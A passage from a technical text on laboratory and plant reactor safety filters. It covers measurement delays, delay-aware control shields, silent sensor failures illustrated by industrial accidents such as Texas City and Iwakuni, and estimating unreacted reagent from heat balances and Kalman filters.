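Safety depends on the total delay between a change in the vessel and an effective response. Suppose the stirrer in the example reactor stops for 30 minutes while the pump keeps running, and 0.3 mol of reagent accumulates. When the stirrer restarts, the reagent reacts at the fast reactor's rate, which doubles with every 10 K rise. With the jacket at 50 °C, the contents warm at 0.5 to 0.6 K/s, passing 60 °C after 18 s and 70 °C after 36 s. A filter that responds when the reading reaches 60 °C has 18 s, counted from when the liquid itself reaches 60 °C, before the liquid passes 70 °C.

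The table compares two arrangements. The 5 s polling interval matches the temperature logging in the jacketed NMR reactor, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Slow probe (τ = 20 s) | Fast probe (τ = 1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reaches 60 °C | 16 s | 1 s |
| Wait for the next poll, at worst | 5 s | 1 s |
| Network and filter | 1 s | 1 s |
| Pump stops, coolant valve opens | 2 s | 2 s |
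| **Total until the feed stops** | **24 s** | **5 s** |
| Jacket becomes fully cold | 30 s | 30 s |
| **Total until full cooling** | **54 s** | **35 s** |

With the slow probe, the contents are at 69 °C when the reading reaches 60 °C, and they pass the limit before the pump stops. With the fast probe, the pump stops 13 s before the contents reach the limit, but this prevents only about 0.2 K of warming because the pump would have added only about 2 mmol in that time. The 0.3 mol of unreacted reagent already in the vessel was enough for 30 K, and stopping the pump does not remove it. In the slow version of the reactor, half the unreacted reagent would still be there 17 minutes after the pump stopped.

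Cooling can slow the reaction of reagent already in the vessel if it starts soon enough. A jacket at 0 °C from the moment the contents passed 60 °C would hold the peak near 65 °C. With the fast probe and a jacket that cools at a steady rate over 30 s, the peak is almost 71 °C. A better thermometer alone is not enough in this case, and the filter would have had to stop the dose while reagent was accumulating. The same delays would hardly matter after a coolant failure in the slow reactor, which takes nearly half an hour to reach the limit.

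### Faster probes and corrected readings

A thinner probe in direct contact with the liquid reduces the sensor's own lag, but it is less durable because the sheath and thermowell protect the element from corrosion and knocks. Seating the existing probe carefully in its thermowell costs little and can reduce lag as much as a new sensor would.

The alternative is to undo the lag in software. Rearranging the sensor equation gives the liquid's temperature from the reading and its slope:

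T = Tₘ + τ × dTₘ/dt

In the steady rise, adding the slope of 0.5 K/s times 20 s restores the missing 10 K, but this correction also amplifies noise. If each reading has random noise of 0.1 K and the filter takes the slope from two readings 1 s apart, the corrected temperature has noise of about 3 K. Fitting a line through ten readings reduces the noise to about 0.3 K but introduces a new delay, because the slope then describes the middle of the window, 4.5 s ago.

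The correction also depends on knowing the time constant, τ. If poor seating has raised τ from 20 s to 30 s, the corrected value is still 5 K low in the steady rise. If τ is actually 10 s, the corrected value is 5 K too high and may cause a false trip. Slope correction also cannot recover a change that is still travelling along a sampling tube.

### Predicting the present from past commands

The filter needs a model to correct for dead time. It estimates the present state from the last measured state and what the equipment has done since. For a composition reading that is 2.3 minutes old, it would add the 23 mmol the pump has delivered in that time and subtract the amount the model predicts has reacted.

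Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, show why measurement delay matters for anything that grows quickly. Their model of COVID-19 in the United States had a fitted delay of 11 days. In mid-March 2020, infections rose from a few thousand to over a hundred thousand in that time, so a policy based on the latest count would have responded to a far smaller epidemic than the real one. To compensate, the team predicted the current state and applied the safety rule to the prediction.

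A safety filter must also account for the delay between a command and its effect. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) explains that, with such a delay, the controller must use the history of commands as well as the current state. The paper's safety guarantee assumes that commands already sent but not yet in effect will keep the system safe, since the controller can't recall them.

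The most direct test is a simulation of one car following another, with a 1.2 s delay between command and acceleration. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, first ran a safety filter that ignored the delay. The car braked too late and violated the limits on both distance and acceleration. With a correct prediction to account for the delay, the car stayed within both limits. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car again came too close. Adding a margin that grows near the safety boundary kept the car within both limits but made it brake earlier.

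A laboratory filter would face larger modelling errors than a wrong delay. The prediction relies on the pump log and an assumed reaction rate, so the bubble and the dead catalyst in the earlier example would make it wrong. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) presents a method that relaxes the need to know the delay exactly. It checks the limits several steps ahead, assuming the command stays constant. In a simulation of a simple moving mass, the constraints held whenever the method checked further ahead than the unknown one-step delay. The method is for linear systems, and a reaction whose rate doubles every 10 K is nonlinear.

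### Shields built for the worst delay

Another approach is to design the filter to account for the delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) treats safety as a game between an agent and an environment that may always make the worst possible move. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield (another name for a safety filter) replaces any action that would take the agent out of this set.

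With a delay of three steps, the shield has only the state from three steps ago and the three actions sent since. It keeps those actions in a queue and uses them to compute every state the system could now be in. It allows a new action only if the action is safe in all of those states. For a reactor, this would mean assuming that none of the recent reagent had reacted unless a reading showed otherwise.

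The team tested such shields in a driving simulator. Cars braked earlier as the delay grew, and no collisions occurred in the scenarios tested. In a second experiment, a robot collected treasure on a grid while avoiding a child. When the delay increased from zero to three steps, the shield still kept the robot safe, but its interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0 per 2,000 steps and the robot's score fell by over a third, from 42.5 to 26.8.

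Computing the shield also takes longer as the delay grows. For a pedestrian crossing, the time rose from 0.8 s without delay to 119 s with a delay of three steps, and each of the last two steps multiplied it by more than three. At one decision every 10 s, a 2.3-minute sampling loop is a delay of 14 steps. If the trend continued, a game of the same size would take years to solve, so a reactor would need a simpler model or a faster measurement.

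Later work has mostly combined these ideas. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the delay-resilient shields in two versions. Pre-shields limit the choices offered to the agent, and post-shields correct the action it chose. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, recommends giving a learning controller a state that accounts for delay and placing a safety filter after the controller. The experiments described here all ran in simulation, and none involved a chemical reactor. They give good reason to think that ignoring a known delay is unsafe, but little evidence of how well prediction would work when reaction rates are uncertain.

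### A frozen stream with a plausible number

All these methods require the age of each reading, which can't be determined from the value alone. Suppose the program that reads the thermometer hangs, and the laboratory server keeps sending the last value, 50.0 °C. A well-controlled reactor should read 50.0 °C, so a range check would find nothing wrong.

Three additions to the data can expose the fault:

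- A timestamp from the moment of measurement gives the reading's age, provided the clocks agree.
- A sequence number, which the instrument raises by one with each new measurement, exposes a repeated value without any clock. A gap in the numbers reveals lost readings.
- A heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals, shows that a program or connection is still working. If it stops, the filter knows that silence does not mean "no change".

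The timestamp has to come from the device, and the heartbeat from the measuring program. If the server stamps values on arrival, every copy of the frozen 50.0 °C reading gets a new time. If the server also generates the heartbeat, it continues while the measuring program hangs. Zhang and colleagues' design addresses the first problem by recording the device's own timestamp alongside the time from a monotonic clock, which only runs forwards, and by logging the offset between clocks. It also flags missing and stale values, and keeps the flag even if software fills the gap by interpolation. A lost heartbeat blocks pending commands. But the software implemented so far stores only the time of arrival, which would not reveal the frozen thermometer.

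The age at which a reading becomes stale depends on how fast the process can change. If the filter's margin allows for 2 K of unseen warming and the contents can heat at 0.5 K/s, a temperature reading is stale after 4 s, so polling every 5 s is too slow. For accumulation during a stalled reaction, which adds 1 K of potential warming per minute, the same margin allows two minutes, which is less than the delay of the NMR loop. Once a reading is stale, the filter should stop treating it as current. A time limit set too close to the normal polling interval would make every small network delay cause a false trip.

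A recent reading can still be wrong. If a thermometer slips out of the liquid, it keeps producing new readings with correct timestamps and rising sequence numbers, but these give the temperature of the air above the liquid.

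## How can a sensor mislead without reporting an error?

A thermometer that has slipped out of the liquid fails silently, which means it keeps reporting believable values with no error flag. A broken wire is less dangerous because many transmitters respond to it with an impossible value that software can recognise. Some silent failures still leave a trace in the data.

### The common silent failures

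| Failure | Typical cause | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Wrong calibration constant, or electronics set for another type of thermocouple | None in the reading alone; an accurate thermometer at the same working temperature disagrees |
| Drift | Ageing of the sensing element, or damage from heat and chemicals | A slow trend that nothing in the process explains |
| Stuck value | A jammed float, or a converter that has stopped responding | No noise and no response to commands |
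| Saturation | A true value beyond the instrument's range | Usually a flat line at the end of the range |
| Fouled probe | A layer of solid or polymer on the tip | A slower, smoother response |
| Probe out of the liquid | A low liquid level, or a probe that has slipped | A slow, weak response to dosing and cooling |
| Blocked pressure line | Crystals or polymer in the narrow tube leading to the gauge | A value close to the pressure at the time of blockage, without the usual small fluctuations |
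| Returned setpoint | Driver software that returns the requested value as if it were a measurement | A jump at each command, then a perfectly constant value |

Automatic control hides a sensor's bias and drift. If the example reactor's thermometer reads 5 K low, the controller warms the contents until the thermometer shows the intended 50 °C, and the true temperature settles at 55 °C. The error is visible in the jacket temperature, which is 51.7 °C instead of the usual 46.7 °C.

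Timestamps and sequence numbers reveal a frozen data stream but not a jammed float or a blocked pressure line, because the electronics still take new samples and every value is recent.

Returning a setpoint in place of a measurement is a software fault, and a similar confusion can arise over whether a command has finished. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that some devices offer a query that waits until earlier commands are complete, while other commands return immediately. Suppose a filter asks the example reactor's cooling unit to bring the jacket to 0 °C and immediately receives the value 0 °C. The jacket takes 30 s to reach that temperature, and never will if the coolant pump has failed, so a filter that treats the returned value as a measurement would rely on cooling that doesn't exist.

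### Which direction of error is dangerous

A reading that is too low is dangerous for an upper limit, such as a maximum temperature, pressure or liquid level, while a reading that is too high is dangerous for a lower limit, such as a minimum coolant flow or stirrer speed. A feed meter that reads low is dangerous because the filter then underestimates how much reagent has been added.

The reactor thermometer can be dangerous whether it reads low or high. A low reading allows the contents to overheat, while a high reading makes the controller overcool them, which lets reagent accumulate. Suppose the reaction rate in the slow version of the example reactor triples with every 10 K. With a correct thermometer, a coolant failure at the end of dosing would produce a peak of 71.6 °C. If the thermometer reads 5 K high, the contents are really at 45 °C, 0.297 mol of reagent remains unreacted, and the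 peak is 74.7 °C. If it reads 5 K low, the contents are at 55 °C but less reagent remains, and the peak is 69.0 °C. If the rate only doubles every 10 K, the effects of temperature and remaining reagent almost cancel, and the peak stays near 72 °C in all three cases. A filter designer therefore can't make a thermometer safe by adjusting it to read high.

### Hot spots in flow reactors

In a flow reactor, the reaction takes place as liquid moves along a tube. A thermometer is easiest to fit at the outlet, but the hottest point is usually some distance before it.

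A simple calculation shows the possible size of the error. Suppose the feed enters at 50 °C, the jacket is also at 50 °C, and complete reaction without cooling would warm the liquid by 50 K. Suppose also that both the reaction and the loss of heat through the wall have a time constant of 10 s. The excess temperature after t seconds in the tube is then

excess = 50 K × (t/10) × e^(−t/10)

The temperature rise peaks at 18.4 K after 10 s and falls to 0.7 K after 60 s. If the liquid moves at 1 cm/s, the contents reach 68.4 °C at 10 cm from the inlet, while a thermometer at 60 cm reads 50.7 °C. The calculation assumes a constant reaction speed, but in practice the reaction would speed up as it warmed, making the hot spot hotter. The hot spot would also move along the tube if the flow changed, so a single thermometer at its usual position could miss it.

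### Inside a microwave vial

Laboratory microwave reactors heat small sealed vials, and many measure temperature with an infrared sensor aimed at the outside of the glass. Obermayer and Kappe (2009) compared this reading with that of an optical-fibre probe inside the vial, keeping the setpoint at 100 °C throughout. They heated bmimBr, an ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid at moderate temperatures) that absorbs microwaves strongly. They also synthesised bmimBr in the vial, a reaction that gives off heat.

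| Experiment | Sensor controlling the heating | Internal temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Heating bmimBr, CEM reactor | Infrared | Peak of about 220 °C |
| Heating bmimBr, Anton Paar reactor | Infrared | About 35 °C above setpoint |
| Same | Internal fibre | No overshoot detected |
| Making bmimBr, CEM reactor, no air cooling | Infrared | About 80 °C above setpoint |
| Same, with compressed-air cooling | Infrared | Close to the infrared reading |
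| Making bmimBr, Anton Paar reactor, glass vial | Either | Overshoot |
| Same reactor, silicon carbide vial | Infrared | No overshoot |

In the worst case, the infrared reading reached 100 °C after about 70 s and appeared well controlled, while the liquid was up to 120 °C hotter than the setpoint. Microwaves heat the liquid directly, and the heat then takes time to pass through the thick glass, so the error comes from both the sensor's location and the delay. Obermayer and Kappe think the true peak was probably even higher, because the fibre's protective sleeve slowed its response. Cutting the initial power to 5 W did not remove the difference.

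The danger is specific to certain mixtures. In ordinary organic solvents, the two sensors agreed very well. A laboratory that validated its infrared sensor with a common solvent would therefore have no evidence that the sensor was accurate in an ionic liquid. Solids are also difficult to measure. *On the accuracy and reproducibility of fiber optic (fo) and infrared (ir)* (Durka, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2010) found that the temperature varied with position even in small solid samples, while the infrared sensor barely registered the variation and consistently read low.

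Better measurement solved the problem when the microwaves were the only source of heat, because the controller could reduce the power. But during the synthesis, the Anton Paar reactor could not cool the vial while heating it, so even using the internal probe to control heating could not stop the reaction from overheating the liquid. The silicon carbide vial worked because its wall conducts heat about a hundred times better than glass and shields the contents from the microwaves.

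### A thermometer above the residue

A thermometer in the wrong place contributed to a fatal fire in 1992 at Hickson & Welch, a chemical factory in Castleford, England. *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994), the official report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how workers set out to clean a 45,500-litre distillation vessel for the first time in 30 years. They passed steam through a coil at the bottom to soften about 34 cm of sludge rich in unstable nitro compounds. They had instructions to keep the temperature below 90 °C.

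The thermometer was above the sludge and measured the air just inside the access opening. About three hours later it read 48 °C, but the steam in the coil was at about 180 °C because of a faulty regulator. Sludge touching the coil began to decompose and heat itself, and a jet of flame killed two people at once and fatally injured three others.

A longer probe might not have prevented the fire. HSE found that a thermometer in the sludge might have given a warning, but could not have followed the temperature differences across the vessel. The 90 °C limit was also unsuitable. The manager had based it only on the temperature at which vapour from the mononitrotoluenes could ignite, and nobody had analysed the sludge or assessed the hazards of heating it. Even with an accurate thermometer, a filter would have been enforcing a limit unrelated to the sludge's stability.

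Probe misplacement is common at bench scale. A semi-batch procedure often starts with a small volume of liquid, which may not reach the thermometer until the pump has added more. If the heater is automatic, the consequences are worse than in Castleford, where people operated the steam by hand, because the probe in the cooler gas reads low and the controller keeps heating. A deep, insulating layer of old residue is less likely in a laboratory vessel that someone empties after each run, but thick pastes and settled solids can produce the same temperature differences over a few centimetres.

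### When the stirring stops

A single thermometer can represent a whole vessel only while something mixes the contents. In 2012, an explosion at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Iwakuni, Japan, killed one person and injured 25. According to the investigation committee's report, published by Mitsui Chemicals (2013), the reactor contained an organic peroxide, and gas bubbling through the liquid stirred it. After a steam failure, an emergency shutdown switched the gas from air to nitrogen, which kept the liquid moving. An operator thought the cooling was too slow and released the interlock (the automatic protection) to return to the normal cooling water. The operator did not notice that this also stopped the nitrogen.

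The cooling coils were in the lower half of the vessel. The operator was watching the temperature near the coils, and it kept falling while the peroxide above them decomposed and heated up. JNIOSH's *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended* (2015), a report by Japan's occupational safety institute, explains that the layers stayed separate because the warm liquid was lighter than the cold liquid below it, so there was no natural circulation. In the institute's tests, the peroxide began to heat itself at 95 °C, one degree below the reactor's normal operating temperature. The explosion came about an hour and a half after the nitrogen stopped. The tank at Himeji exploded after a similar separation, and the French accident database ARIA lists the temperature of its uncooled upper layers as 87 °C the day before.

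The Iwakuni reactor had two thermometers in its upper liquid and three beside the coils, according to Mitsui Chemicals. The upper ones showed an abnormal rise about an hour and a half before the explosion, but the operator was relying on the thermometer near the coils. A filter that read only the temperature used for control would also have missed the rise.

In a 1993 accident at Griesheim, Germany, the reactor temperature was normal even though much of the nitro compound in the vessel had not reacted. *How the study of accident case histories can prevent runaway reaction accidents* (Gustin, 2001) recounts that operators forgot to restart a stirrer before adding sodium hydroxide in methanol to the nitro compound. The two liquids formed layers and reacted only partly. The reaction normally needed cooling to stay at 80 °C, but this time the operators had to heat the vessel to reach that temperature,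 which was the warning sign. When someone started the stirrer, only 45% of the nitro compound had reacted. The remaining reactants underwent a runaway reaction that reached at least 160 °C, and about ten tonnes of the mixture escaped.

The Seveso accident is a weaker example of an undetected hot layer, although it is often cited as one. Salim and Sharratt describe heat reaching the top layer from the jacket. Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, favours Theofanous's 1981 explanation, in which the vessel's dry upper walls, at about 300 °C, radiated heat onto the unstirred liquid and warmed a thin surface layer to 220–230 °C. Gustin argues that no overheating was necessary, because the mixture could have begun to decompose slowly at 160 or 170 °C and accelerated later. Even the last recorded temperature is uncertain, since Hailwood gives both 158 °C and 185 °C. The reactor was also unattended during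 the final hours, so no reading misled anyone then. The accident is good evidence that leaving a reactive mixture hot and unstirred is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a better-placed thermometer would have revealed the problem.

These lessons partly apply to a laboratory. Heat takes roughly a quarter of an hour to spread through 1 cm of still liquid and about a day to spread through 10 cm, so a hot upper layer can persist even in a one-litre vessel. But a small vessel has more wall area per litre and loses heat faster, so slow self-heating like that at Iwakuni is less likely to run away on the bench. The lesson from Griesheim applies more directly, because reagent can accumulate in an unstirred flask within minutes and react within seconds once mixing starts.

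### A level that fell while the tower filled

The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. During a start-up, operators pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, compares the level readings with the true levels it calculated afterwards:

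| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Calculated true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, end of first filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom of the tower and measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged body. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the push no longer changed with level, but it still depended on the liquid's density. CSB's tests showed that the submerged instrument would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. As the tower heated up, the liquid's density fell to about 0.55 times that of water, so the reading fell slowly instead of staying flat, as a saturated instrument's reading usually does. Just before the overflow, it was 78% (0.55/0.705).

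Technicians should have calibrated the instrument for the hot liquid, but its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed something else. Correct calibration would have prevented the false fall in the reading but still not shown the true level, because the instrument could not measure above its span.

Other safeguards also failed. A separate high-level switch did not sound, probably because its parts were worn and binding. The sight glass was too dirty to see through. The instrument's own high-level alarm did sound, but operators routinely filled the tower above the level in the written procedure, and the alarm stayed on throughout. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter and sight glass before the start-up, but supervisors had postponed the transmitter's repair. CSB attributes the disaster to failings at all levels of the company, so the misleading reading was one cause among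 many.

Some laboratory instruments also depend on the properties of the fluid. A flow meter calibrated with one gas or liquid can be wrong by a constant factor with another. A laboratory filter can easily keep a running total of everything that has entered and left the vessel. The Texas City operators lacked this advantage, and CSB criticised their control-room display for not making the imbalance between the flows clear.

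### What calibration and proof tests detect

Calibration compares an instrument with a more accurate reference, preferably at several points across its range. It finds bias, scale errors and drift since the last calibration. It doesn't show whether the probe will be in the liquid during the next experiment, so the Hickson & Welch thermometer could have passed a calibration that morning and still measured the wrong thing.

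In a proof test, a technician creates the condition that a safety device should detect and checks that the alarm or valve responds. The test has to include the part that might fail. At Texas City, technicians tested a high-level alarm on another vessel every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm responded, but the float had a hole and was full of liquid, so it probably could not rise as intended. CSB concluded that the hole had probably formed before the accident. The manufacturer's test method was to raise the liquid around the float, which would have revealed the fault.

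An operator can test the reactor thermometer before dosing begins by changing the jacket temperature by a few kelvin and checking that the reading follows at its usual speed. This can reveal a stuck value, a reading that repeats the setpoint instead of the measured temperature, or a probe that is out of the liquid. It can't reveal a constant bias, and the result holds only for the liquid level and stirring at the time of the test.

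A fault that arises between tests stays hidden until the next test. If a fault is equally likely to occur at any time, testing every six months leaves it undiscovered for three months on average. An instrument that fails this way once in ten years therefore has an unnoticed fault 2.5% of the time.

Drift between calibrations requires an error allowance:

allowance = error left after calibration + fastest expected drift × time between calibrations

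Suppose technicians can set the example reactor's thermometer to within 0.2 K, and the largest drift they have found over six months is 0.6 K. The error allowance is then 0.8 K with calibration every six months and 1.4 K with yearly calibration. With yearly calibration, a filter enforcing the 70 °C limit would have to act by 68.6 °C to allow for these errors alone. That is a small loss from a 20 K margin, but 1.4 K is a large error in the 3.3 K difference between reactor and jacket temperatures used to estimate heat flow.

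The calculation depends on technicians recording the error they find before they adjust the instrument, because adjustment erases the evidence of drift. The largest drift seen so far is also only a guide to future drift, particularly when there have been few calibrations or the instrument's use has changed. One of Obermayer and Kappe's infrared sensors drifted by 15 °C after 30 minutes of heating a solvent at 200 °C, probably because the reactor around it had warmed up. No practical calibration interval covers drift that fast, so the filter would need to compare the sensor's reading with an internal probe's during the run.

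### Why a normal reading proves little

A common software check accepts any value within a plausible range, such as 20 to 80 °C. Almost every fault described here would pass this check. The Hickson & Welch thermometer read 48 °C, the Griesheim reactor was at its usual 80 °C, and the Texas City level reading was within the instrument's scale.

A narrower range helps less than it seems to, because a reading is evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have produced a different value. Suppose a working thermometer reads within 1 K of the 50 °C setpoint 99% of the time, and a faulty driver always returns the setpoint. If the filter initially gives the fault a probability of 1%, a reading within that range raises it to 1.01%. A reading of 50 °C is strong evidence against this fault just after the filter changes the setpoint to 45 °C, because a working thermometer would still read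 close to 50 °C while the faulty driver would return 45 °C.

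## How can a filter estimate what no sensor measures?

A reaction releases heat as it proceeds. A filter can add up that heat and subtract it from the heat that all the added reagent could release to estimate how much reagent is left. The method needs only temperatures, the pump log and a few constants, but it turns modest errors into large ones. Algorithms that also use a model of the reaction can do better if the model is roughly right.

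### From two temperatures to an amount of reagent

Rearranging the heat balance gives the heat-flow estimate, the rate of heat release inferred from reactor and jacket temperatures:

Q = C × dT/dt + UA × (T − Tⱼ)

When the example reactor holds steady at 50 °C with its jacket at 46.7 °C, the first term is zero and the second is 16.7 W. If the contents were instead warming at 0.01 K/s, the first term would add 10 W.

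Adding up Q from the start of the dose gives the total heat released, and the unreacted reagent follows:

heat released = C × (T − T₀) + UA × ∫(T − Tⱼ) dt

unreacted reagent = reagent added − heat released / heat per mole

T₀ is the temperature when dosing began. The calculation needs the heat of reaction but not the reaction rate, so it works equally well for the fast and slow versions of the reactor.

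Random noise does little harm to the total. With noise of 0.1 K and readings one second apart, the dT/dt term alone has noise of about 140 W, about eight times the signal of 16.7 W. In the total, the same term depends only on the first and latest temperatures, where an error of 0.1 K contributes only 0.1 kJ. Constant errors do more harm to the total because they accumulate with every second of integration.

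### How a small error hides reagent

Suppose the pump has delivered the whole dose, which could release 50 kJ, and the reaction has released 40 kJ so far. The remaining 10 kJ could warm the contents by 10 K. During the dose, the contents were on average 2.67 K warmer than the jacket. With the correct wall coefficient of 5 W/K, the filter calculates that 40 kJ has been released. If it assumes 6 W/K, it calculates 48 kJ, which leaves only 2 kJ, so it estimates that the unreacted reagent could warm the contents by 2 K instead of 10 K.

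A 20% error in the coefficient becomes an 80% error in the calculated accumulation, because the accumulation is a small difference between two large numbers. The same error would make the slow reactor look safe. At the end of dosing, it holds enough unreacted reagent to heat it by 21.6 K, which exceeds the 20 K margin, but the filter would calculate 15.9 K. A coefficient above 6.25 W/K would at least be detectable in the first case, because the calculated accumulation would be negative.

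Temperature errors have a similar effect. If the measured difference between reactor and jacket is 0.5 K too large, the filter counts an extra 2.5 W. Over the 3,000 s dose this adds up to 7.5 kJ, and the filter underestimates the potential warming by 7.5 K. The 1.4 K error allowance for yearly calibration would add up to 21 kJ, more than the whole margin. An operator can remove most of a constant offset by holding the reactor at 50 °C before dosing. With no reaction, any steady difference comes from the sensors, the stirrer or heat loss to the room, and the filter can subtract it.

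### Changes during the dose

The wall coefficient and the other terms in the balance can also change while the reaction runs.

| Change | Effect on the heat balance | Estimated unreacted reagent |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled wall or thicker mixture | Less heat crosses the wall per kelvin than assumed | Too low |
| Side reaction that releases heat | The filter counts its heat as the intended reaction's | Too low |
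| Rising liquid level | The liquid touches more wall, so more heat crosses per kelvin | Too high |
| Evaporation | Vapour carries heat away without crossing the wall | Too high |
| Cold feed | The feed absorbs heat that the filter doesn't count | Too high |

Underestimating the accumulation is dangerous, and overestimating it causes false trips. If fouling lowered the coefficient steadily from 5 to 4 W/K while the reaction released 40 kJ, a filter that still assumed 5 W/K would calculate 44.6 kJ and underestimate the accumulation by almost half. A side reaction can cause a worse error. If 0.03 mol of reagent decomposed and released 300 kJ/mol, the filter would count 0.09 mol as reacted.

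Evaporating 5 g of water takes about 12 kJ, so a small loss of vapour can look like a serious accumulation. A reflux condenser, which cools the vapour and returns it as liquid, adds a second route for heat to leave. Wiss, Stoessel and Kille (1990) found in *Determination of Heats of Reaction under Refluxing Conditions* that accuracy under reflux depended strongly on the experimental conditions, including the temperatures of the reactor lid and reflux equipment. The 0.9 W absorbed by the cold feed was tolerable in the momentary balance, but it adds up to 2.7 kJ over the dose.

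### Measuring the wall coefficient, or avoiding it

A calibration pulse measures the coefficient directly. Mettler Toledo, a maker of reaction calorimeters (reactors designed to measure heat), describes releasing a known amount of heat while recording the reactor and jacket temperatures. In the example reactor, a 10 W electric heater would raise the steady temperature difference by 2 K if the coefficient were 5 W/K, and by 1.67 K if it were 6 W/K. The contents respond with a time constant of C/UA, or 200 s, so a full test takes about ten minutes. The pump would add 0.1 mol of reagent in that time, so operators usually calibrate before and after a reaction and can miss a change in between.

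Temperature oscillation calorimetry repeats the test continuously. The controller adds a small wave to the temperature, and software calculates the coefficient from the response at the wave's frequency. According to Li, Ye and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic estimation of the overall heat transfer coefficient in temperature oscillation calorimetry*, the conventional calculation can be badly wrong during a strong exotherm because the underlying temperature drifts during the oscillation. Their method fits only the response at the wave's frequency within a moving window, and requires the estimate to change gradually and stay above a calibrated minimum.

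Li and colleagues report accurate tracking during intense heating in an experiment with a controllable electric heater. The heater was a good choice for a first test because its true output is known, but it can't reproduce wall fouling or a thickening mixture. The minimum value also needs to be chosen carefully, because if fouling took the real coefficient below it, the estimate would stay too high and the filter would underestimate the unreacted reagent.

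A second energy balance requires neither the wall coefficient nor a reaction rate. The heat carried away by the coolant equals the coolant's flow rate times its specific heat times its temperature rise between inlet and outlet. Maestri and Rota, in *Simple monitoring of semibatch polymerization processes*, add this to the heat that has warmed the contents and the feed, then divide the sum by the heat that the added reagent could release. The result, X, is the percentage of the added reagent that has reacted.

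The industrial data come from a 20 m³ reactor making an acrylic polymer. In one batch, the mixture thickened after about 70% of the monomer (the reagent that forms the polymer) was added, and the wall coefficient fell to about a quarter of its original value. In another, the reaction slowed after about 40% was added. An older indicator, which combines reaction speed and heat removal, fell sharply in both batches. X fell only in the batch where the reaction slowed, so a filter using it could have stopped that feed without interrupting the other. Two batches are a small sample, but in them the method distinguished a dangerous event from a harmless one using ordinary plant instruments.

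The method is harder to use on the bench, where thermostats pump coolant quickly. At 20 g of water per second, 16.7 W warms the coolant by only 0.2 K, and an error of 0.05 K in that rise adds up to 12.5 kJ over the dose. At 2 g/s, the rise is 2 K and the same error adds up to 1.25 kJ, but such a slow flow would leave less cooling for an emergency. Heat from a side reaction appears as progress in the second balance, as it does in the first.

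### When the readings cannot decide

A quantity is observable if the available readings contain enough information to determine it. Suppose the example reactor is steady at 50 °C, its jacket is at 47.3 °C, and the filter does not know the wall coefficient. The reaction could be releasing 16.7 W and consuming reagent as fast as the pump adds it, with a clean wall that passes 6.25 W/K. It could also be releasing only 13.3 W behind a poorer wall that passes 5 W/K, in which case reagent is accumulating at 2 mmol per minute. Both cases fit the readings equally well. More readings of the same kind, however accurate, would not distinguish them, because such readings determine only the ratio of heat release to wall coefficient, Q/UA.

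A change in the jacket temperature can separate them, because the contents would follow with a time constant of 160 s in the first case and 200 s in the second. The coolant balance would also separate them, because it measures Q without using the wall coefficient. Observability therefore depends on the reactor's sensors and on what the equipment is doing at the time.

Schei (2007), in *On-line Estimation for Process Control and Optimization Applications*, advises that designers should normally estimate only parameters that steady readings can determine, and about as many of them as there are measurements, because a plant seldom provides suitable disturbances on demand. *Simultaneous state and parameter estimation* (2020) chooses which parameters to estimate by sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a change in each unknown quantity would alter the readings. Its example is a reactor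 with three state variables, several uncertain parameters and two measurements.

If the reaction kinetics are known, a filter can estimate concentration from temperature without adding up the heat released since the start. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) does this for a continuously fed reactor, using reactor and jacket temperatures and assuming known kinetics and heat transfer. In the slow example reactor, the reaction releases 66.7 W per mole of unreacted reagent, so a heat release of 14.4 W implies that 0.216 mol remains.

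Old errors don't carry over into this estimate, but it depends entirely on the assumed reaction rate. If the filter assumed the fast reaction, the same 14.4 W would imply less than 0.01 mol. If the catalyst is dead, the reaction releases no heat, and the calculation gives zero unreacted reagent even though the whole dose is still in the vessel. The running total is correct in that case because it counts what the pump has added.

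### Predict, compare and correct

A Kalman filter estimates a system's state by combining a model's prediction with sensor readings, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. Unlike a safety filter, it doesn't block commands. One update for the slow reactor goes as follows.

1. **Predict.** From the previous estimate, the pump log and the reaction rate, the algorithm predicts 0.200 mol of unreacted reagent, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 0.03 mol. That amount should release 13.3 W.
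2. **Compare.** The heat-flow estimate is 15.3 W, with a standard deviation of 2 W. The residual, the difference between reading and prediction, is 2 W.
3. **Correct.** An error of 0.03 mol would change the heat release by 2 W, so the prediction and the reading are equally uncertain. The algorithm moves halfway, adds 0.015 mol, and arrives at 0.215 mol with a standard deviation of 0.021 mol.

In symbols:

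new estimate = prediction + L × (reading − predicted reading)

L = P × H / (H² × P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its standard deviation), R is the variance of the reading, and H is the change in the reading per mole of reagent, here 66.7 W/mol. The gain L comes to 0.0075 mol per watt. With several unknowns, these quantities become matrices. A temperature reading can then correct a concentration estimate because the model relates temperature to concentration.

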